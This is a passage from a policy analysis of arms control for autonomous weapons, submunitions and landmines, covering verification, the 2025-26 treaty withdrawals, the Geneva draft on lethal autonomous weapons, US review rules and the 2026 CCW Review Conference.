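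This makes sense if the alternative is a bomblet with no sensor. The M26's submunitions cannot detect targets, so a sensor that makes a submunition attack only one vehicle-like object improves control over where the explosion happens. The limit on the number of submunitions also reduces the total blast area by more than the heavier charges increase it. If the charge is proportional to the submunition's weight, a four-kilogram submunition has a blast area about 7.4 times that of a 0.2-kilogram one. Nine of the larger submunitions cover about as much area as 66 of the smaller ones, roughly a tenth of what the M26 covers.

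The third condition requires the submunition to detect a single "target object" but sets no standard for telling a military vehicle from a civilian one. A submunition could therefore meet the condition and still accurately hit a civilian lorry that its sensors mistook for an armoured vehicle. The exclusion also does not limit how many shells an army may fire.

It also sets no limit on how long a submunition may search, perhaps because the negotiators had in mind weapons that search for seconds while they fall. A missile that released nine five-kilogram drones, each able to search for vehicles for an hour, could apparently meet all five conditions. Its crew would know much less than a BONUS crew does about what the weapons would find. The conditions on number and weight would still work as intended, but the sensor condition would permit far more autonomy than it did in 2008.

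### What an inspector can check

Payload is easier to verify than control, although not always easy. An inspector can weigh a submunition and count how many are in a shell. Nuclear treaties have relied on similar measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. The two missiles had different warhead arrangements, so inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

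Range is harder to establish because it depends on fuel, flight path and load. The same treaty collapsed in 2019 after a long dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia put its maximum range at 480 kilometres, just below the 500-kilometre limit, while the United States said it had flown much further in tests. Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officials, but this did not settle the dispute.

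Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent of these measurements. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network to see how it reaches its results, but the methods are not mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept. The technology also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and private companies develop much of it.

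That is a serious problem for any rule about how well software identifies targets. A rule requiring human approval is easier to check because an inspector only has to establish that the weapon cannot fire without a signal from a person, which does not require understanding the network.

It can be hard to tell whether a treaty bans a weapon, because one piece of hardware may have several modes. The US Army's Spider system is a network of anti-personnel munitions whose operator receives an alert when someone approaches and decides whether to detonate one. The original design also included a "battlefield override" that would have let the victim set off the munition. Turning it on could have changed Spider from a weapon that the Mine Ban Treaty allows into one that it bans, with no visible change to the munition on the ground. The Army later dropped the feature.

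Rules differ greatly in how well they can be verified:

| Subject of the rule | Possible check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and number of charges | Weigh and count them | Gaining access to the weapons |
| Range | Examine the missile and watch its flight tests | Lighter loads and different flight paths |
| Time until deactivation | Test a large sample | Rare failures |
| Detection of a single target | Test the sensors and software | Conditions that the tests did not include |
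| Human approval of each attack | Examine the firing system and records of use | Hidden modes and careless approval |

Some controls on a weapon are physical limits, such as a drone's battery life, fuel or number of missiles. They cap the harm even if nobody approves the targets, but checking them takes work. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that no more than 1 in 1,000 remotely delivered anti-personnel mines still work after 120 days. To be 95 per cent sure that a type of mine meets this standard, testers need to find about 3,000 in a row that have stopped working. The protocol also requires that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and 29 successes in a row are enough to show that with the same confidence.

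In 2013 Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed a way to collect evidence of human approval. Armed forces would record each attack, including what the sensors detected and what the operator did. They would also calculate a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole record, and deposit it with an international body. The record could stay secret. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the accused state could release the record, and inspectors could recalculate the hash to check that the record had not been altered, since even a tiny change would produce a different hash.

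This would make it hard to rewrite a record after an accusation, but it would not prove that the original was accurate or that the state had recorded every attack. A log could also show that the operator pressed a button without showing whether they had examined the target. The proposal would work best if inspectors could compare the records with other evidence, such as wreckage, radio signals and the number of weapons a unit had used.

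Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their systems without agreeing to limits. These may be easier to negotiate than inspections, but they depend more on trust. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that CCW members agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. Those members will have to decide how much evidence of control to demand.

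Not every arms treaty needs strict verification. The mine and cluster-munition conventions rely mainly on states' own reports and have procedures for questioning a state suspected of a breach. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use of these weapons by any member since governments adopted the convention in 2008. That is a good record, although the armies most likely to use cluster munitions mostly never joined. It also helps that the remains of a cluster attack are easy to recognize.

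### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention on 6 March 2025. The *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2025) called this the first withdrawal from a multilateral treaty banning a whole class of weapons. According to Humanity & Inclusion, the convention still has 112 full members, and 12 more states have signed but not ratified it.

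Lithuania had never owned or used cluster munitions. In its formal notice, *Lithuania* (United Nations, 2024), it said that it had hoped its neighbours would follow its example, but that one of them had attacked Ukraine and used the weapons widely there. Lithuania therefore wanted a full range of defensive weapons. It added that newer cluster munitions were more precise and had self-destruct features, which reduced the danger to civilians.

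The technical argument is the weaker part of Lithuania's case. Lithuania could have bought BONUS or SMArt 155 shells without leaving the convention, because they meet its conditions. It needed to withdraw only to acquire weapons that fail at least one condition, such as those with many small bomblets. Self-destruct mechanisms may make those weapons safer than older ones, but the M85's record in Lebanon is a reason to distrust safety claims based on tests.

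Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be members on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Lebanon has since joined and that the treaty now has 162 members.

All five countries cited the threat from Russia, which has never been a member of the treaty. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* said the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Poland's notice, circulated by the United Nations (2025), says staying in the treaty put Poland at a "grave disadvantage", because an enemy could exploit its restraint.

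In these explanations, the governments concluded that obeying the rule had become too great a military disadvantage when their most likely enemy did not obey it. A more accurate legal test would not have answered that objection. The governments did not dispute that mines harm civilians or that a victim-activated weapon is hard to control. Critics of the withdrawals reply that the military value of mines is too small to justify the harm. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that some delegations made this argument when the members met in December 2025, while others acknowledged the departing states' security concerns.

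The withdrawals are already leading to production. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028, according to The National.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this, since the treaty has no provision for suspension. According to The National, the latest *Landmine Monitor* says Ukraine has been producing and using anti-personnel mines, including some dropped by drones.

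The United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, is also relaxing its policy on mines. Abramson writes that a Pentagon memo of 2 December 2025 removed geographic limits on their use and let senior commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. Washington thus relies on the duration test in the 1996 mines protocol, which it has joined, rather than the Mine Ban Treaty's test of who sets off the mine.

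The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty also remain bound by the 1996 protocol. If they scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, the mines must meet the 30-day and 120-day standards. They may lay longer-lasting mines by hand if they fence the minefield and keep watch over it. But the protocol excuses an army from those duties if enemy action drives it off the land, which is quite likely at a border minefield during an invasion. The mines would then remain active with nobody keeping civilians away.

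## Which limits states now propose for autonomous weapons

The 1996 mines protocol is one of five protocols to the CCW, and many governments want to add another on autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings in Geneva on what it might contain. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states could have blocked the group's report, which was adopted on 4 September 2026.

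This section quotes the Geneva text from a draft dated 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and uses statements from the September session to show where later versions differ. The December draft has no limit on explosive weight, yield or area of effect, and none of the changes the chair explained in September added one. The text addresses payload only indirectly, through a rule about the effects of an attack.

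### Which weapons the text covers

The draft applies to weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target, such as "tanks" or "radars". It also counts if its user only wants to damage objects or injure people. Although the official term is "lethal autonomous weapon system", the draft would cover a drone that attacks only empty radar vans.

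The word "identify" caused a long argument. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the draft that states discussed in September 2025 had only "select and engage". Adding "identify" as a third function could narrow the definition, because a manufacturer could argue that the engineer who loaded a picture of a tank into the software had already identified the target. The sentence about parameters is meant to prevent this, but *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers thought that sentence inadequate.

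Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair explained the final wording and stressed the words "is capable of", according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the group had rejected definitions based on the purpose of its design or its primary function. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode therefore seems to qualify even if its crew normally approves every shot. This makes it harder for a state to avoid the rules by pointing to the mode it usually selects.

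The adopted text also excludes a weapon from the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if they have chosen only a category of targets and the weapon picks the individual objects within it.

On this reading, the CBU-105 and its 40 skeets would fall outside the definition when an aircrew releases them over a column of vehicles it has found. The Harpy would fall inside it, because its crew specifies only that it should attack radars. The BONUS shell is harder to place, because gunners may fire it either at vehicles a scout has seen or at an area where they only expect some.

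Another proposal would have required people to determine the moment of the attack as well as the target. One delegation objected that the important question is who determines the target, according to a United Nations transcript. Suppose an officer selects a command vehicle, and a loitering munition waits an hour for it to leave a garage. The officer has made the choice the delegation considers most important, but a bus may have stopped beside the garage during that hour, and the officer did not decide to attack with a bus nearby.

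The definition depends on whether a person chooses the target, so it leaves out some very destructive weapons. It excludes a 900-kilogram bomb if an officer chose the building to strike. It also excludes the process in which software proposes targets and people approve them, even within seconds. General international humanitarian law still applies to those attacks, but the new text would add no further rules for them.

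### Effects that users can anticipate and limit

The rule most relevant to payload forbids the use of autonomous weapons whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". These effects depend on what the weapon strikes and how far the explosion reaches. A commander who does not know what the weapon will strike has to consider the reach of the explosion everywhere the weapon might strike.

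Suppose an autonomous weapon may attack any one of *n* vehicles in a town, and its warhead endangers people within a radius *r*. If the circles do not overlap, the area in which the commander must consider who might be hurt is:

$$A = n\pi r^2$$

With 20 vehicles and a radius of 10 metres, that area is about 6,300 square metres, slightly less than a football pitch. With a radius of 100 metres, it is about 0.63 square kilometres, which could include schools and blocks of flats.

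If a person chooses the vehicle, *n* falls from 20 to 1. To shrink the area 20-fold with a smaller warhead instead, designers would have to divide the radius by about 4.5. If blast causes all the harm, the cube-root law then requires a charge about 89 times smaller. In this example, having a person choose the target greatly reduces the danger, but a heavy warhead still endangers many people after that choice.

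The rule covers both control and payload but sets no figure for either, which makes it flexible but hard to enforce. The words "as required by IHL" refer to existing law, under which the commander estimates the effects beforehand. The ICRC regards the rule as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so the rule would add little for a state that already takes that ban seriously.

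A related clause concerns how well people can predict and explain what a weapon does. Observers complained in January 2026 that the December draft had dropped earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. By July the draft required all three, as well as explainability. Some delegations said these were not agreed legal terms. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair also changed a requirement that states ensure people understand a weapon. States would only have to ensure that it can be understood.

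### Human judgement and control

The December draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. It does not require a person to approve each attack, which would be contradictory in rules for weapons that attack without approval. Instead it lists measures that states "should" take. One is a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The other main measures correspond closely to the terms of the damage-potential model:

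| Measure in the December draft | What it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of targets | Harm from one wrong attack | Which types |
| Limits on duration | Time a faulty weapon keeps attacking | Any maximum |
| Limits on area | Number of objects it may wrongly attack | Any maximum |
| Limits on number of attacks | Wrong attacks by each weapon | Number of weapons |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | Time a faulty weapon stays dangerous | Whether anyone can recall it |
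| Use only against military objects within a perimeter | Harm to civilians | How the weapon recognises such objects |

The limit on the number of attacks may do little against swarms. It covers the engagements that autonomous weapons "can undertake autonomously", but the draft does not specify whether to count them per weapon or per operation. If the limit is one attack per weapon, a force could launch 500 single-use drones and make 500 attacks without exceeding it. The draft mentions "the scale of the operation", so a treaty could limit the total instead, which would address Russell's concern about scalability much better.

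States also do not have to keep a person "on the loop". The deactivation clause joins its options with "and/or", so a weapon that nobody can contact would comply if it destroyed itself after failing to find a target. Human control can then end at launch, as long as the limits chosen beforehand are tight enough.

Another measure prevents a weapon from "significantly" changing its own mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning in the field. Some observers worried about how much "significantly" would allow. In September the chair said the text now used "material" throughout, because words like "substantially" were ambiguous.

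States removed or weakened several limits before adoption. By July 2026 the draft no longer confined autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. A ban on use alone lets a state stockpile a weapon and decide in wartime whether using it would be lawful.

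The phrase about human control also appears to have changed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that on 1 September the organisation urged delegations to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" in the nearly final text. If that is the adopted order, a government could argue that the control need not be human, and that a software limit on where a drone may fly is enough. The old wording excluded this argument, whereas the new order would only make it harder to sustain, because it still requires human judgment.

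Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. Austria also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had acknowledged when he presented the report that each delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. His summary of the adopted text still includes a specification of how control and human judgement are exercised, so the measures survived in some form.

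### The case for banning weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and all those that target people. The treaty would also restrict other autonomous weapons, including by limiting their targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is a lawful target can become legally protected in seconds, by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, and software may not detect the change. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons. Its proposed ban covers any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase used in the Mine Ban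 Treaty.

The restriction on objects has a similar reason. People choose the category of target, but the weapon may find the object hours later, so the category needs to be one whose members rarely become civilian in between. A bus carrying troops in the morning is a lawful target during the journey but may be back in civilian service by the afternoon, whereas a tank would still be a military object.

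Under these rules, a quadcopter that hunts people with a pistol would be illegal however little harm it could do. An autonomous aircraft with a heavy bomb could still attack tanks if it complied with the rule on effects. The ICRC's case is convincing for surrender and for buses, but restricting target types doesn't protect a family in the house beside the tank. Their safety depends on the size of the warhead and on someone checking the surroundings.

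Such a ban would also have a military drawback. Small drones in Ukraine commonly attack soldiers on foot as well as vehicles, and armies would have to leave the attacks on soldiers to pilots. Supporters of the ban accept this, and some would say the ban is meant to have that effect.

Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also warns that the Geneva talks increasingly treat control as a means of complying with the law. The coalition values human control over killing for ethical reasons too, so software that made fewer errors, or even obeyed the law perfectly, would not answer its objection about who should decide to kill. This position conflicts with that of scholars such as Heller, who expects machines to comply better than soldiers do.

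Human Rights Watch likewise wants the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, and references to human rights law, which applies outside war. It was willing to leave both issues until negotiations. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

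### Governments for and against a treaty

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument of some kind.

Austria told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that different national interpretations could undermine international law. It also thought another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Russia took the opposite view at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It considers existing law fully applicable, sees no convincing argument for preventive bans, and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It agrees human control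 is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States also opposes a binding treaty and prefers national guidelines. According to Reuters, it sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes the United States, Russia, India and Israel as mainly responsible for preventing negotiations at the previous review conference. The United States then proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which found little support. Israel has argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate.

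Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus in September on several conditions. Its delegate said the text creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty. Turkey reads "must" in the text as describing only the obligations each state already has. In its view, the references to control do not require constant direct control at every phase, and a weapon may act by itself within a mission that a human has authorised. Turkey also rejected any duty to share source code or training data. Without access to these, outsiders could find it much harder to check how a weapon selects targets.

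China takes a middle position. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the countries calling for new law, but only on the use of autonomous weapons. In September 2026 China said it supported developing rules by consensus within the CCW.

These positions differ in what they treat as the main test:

| Government or organisation | Preferred rule | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest | Effects and target type |
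| Stop Killer Robots | Ban weapons that target people or escape meaningful control | Target type and control |
| Human Rights Watch | Binding bans and limits, extended to weapons that target people | Control and target type |
| Austria, Brazil and other treaty supporters | Binding protocol based on the Geneva text | Control and effects |
| United States | National rules and flexible human judgement | Control, as each state applies it |
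| Russia | Existing law, with no new bans | Control, as each state defines it |
| Israel | Existing law | Effects, under general rules |
| Turkey | Non-binding framework | Human authorisation beforehand |

None of these states proposes a limit on payload. This is partly because the negotiators' mandate concerns autonomy, and weapons with human operators can carry heavy payloads too. But attacks on civilians are also unlawful whether or not a weapon is autonomous, and several parties still want a special rule on which types of target autonomous weapons may attack. The parties could also agree that weapons which choose their own targets may carry only small warheads in towns.

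### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

Almost everyone at the Geneva talks accepts that the amount of human control needed depends on the situation. The difficulty is settling how much is enough in each case and who should decide.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a "differentiated" method, in which the required human control depends on the kind of weapon and how a force uses it. In every case, however, they require human control to help prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon fails, keep someone legally responsible, and leave decisions about people's lives to beings capable of moral judgement.

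They draw on five levels of control described by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person considers a specific target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks without human involvement.

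The first three levels are semi-autonomous, the fourth corresponds to a supervised autonomous weapon, and the fifth to a fully autonomous one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter levels by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. A state could use a less strict level only in cases that governments had listed in an international agreement. A gun that defends a ship against missiles is an obvious candidate for that list.

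The main difference from the Geneva text is who decides how much human control is required. Under "context-appropriate" control, a government can decide for itself that the context justifies very little. If the rule were a default with a list of exceptions, the government would need other governments to agree to an exception first. That would protect civilians better, but it would also give states that already resist a treaty another reason to oppose it.

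*Taming Killer Robots* (2019), by the American military lawyer Adam Cook, assesses control by time, geography and discernment, which is roughly how well the weapon can tell its intended target from everything else. The three can partly compensate for one another. A simple sensor may be acceptable for ten minutes over a patch of open sea, while a weapon that searches a town for hours would need extremely good discernment.

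Such a test measures the chance of hitting the wrong object better than it measures the consequences. Two drones with the same sensor, search time and area could receive the same result even if one carries a hand grenade and the other a 400-kilogram charge. Payload could easily be added as a fourth factor, so that a heavier warhead would shorten the permitted search or raise the required level of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini's method already allows for this, because the level of control they demand depends partly on the kind of weapon.

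### The Pentagon's review rules

The United States uses an internal procedure to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. It added that human judgment does not necessarily mean manual control.

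The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, whether the weapon has been tested realistically and can keep to the commander's limits on time and area. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

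Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

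The exemptions from the review depend on supervision, target type, defensive purpose and the kind of force, not on the amount of explosive. An autonomous quadcopter that shoots people with a pistol needs the review, while a Patriot battery that defends a base can be exempt even though its missiles are far more destructive. A semi-autonomous aircraft can drop the heaviest conventional bombs without the review, though other rules on targeting still apply.

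Payload can still influence a review, because the directive is meant to reduce the consequences of failures as well as their probability. But it sets no warhead size above which officials must be stricter. They might approve two versions of a drone on the same test results even if one carried ten times as much explosive.

The deadline for updating the directive under the June 2026 presidential memorandum passed on 3 September. No revised text is publicly known, so the 2023 version remains the best evidence of the American rules.

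### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, limits on autonomous weapons also became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons with no human in the loop. He did not call for a permanent ban, saying such weapons might prove essential for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how the armed forces made operational decisions.

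The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The public statements show a disagreement about who sets the limits, but they don't show that the Pentagon had asked for Claude to control a particular weapon. Anthropic's exception depended on human control and reliability, and would have applied equally to a small drone and a heavy bomber.

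### The 2026 vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee can act by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which could produce a binding protocol, a few opponents were enough to block negotiations.

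The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

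The expert group will also recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could become a binding protocol or remain a political document. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. States can again discuss the bans on targeting people, the restriction to objects that are military by nature and the deleted rule on manufacture. They could also discuss a limit on payload if any state proposed one.

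Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and that van Rooijen warned that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told CNA that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

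Both assessments have some basis. The expert group's new mandate is to develop an instrument, whereas its 2023 mandate was only to produce elements of one. But the governments that opposed binding rules gave up very little, since they can still insist on a voluntary document in 2028 or refuse to agree to any document.

Treaty supporters have another option under Article 8 of the CCW. If a state formally proposes a new protocol and a majority of members agree, which now means 65, the UN secretary-general must call a conference to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 members that say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, so the proposal would have a majority if nearly all of them supported it. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so a determined opponent could still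 block the result. Supporters could avoid that by negotiating outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States would then probably stay away.
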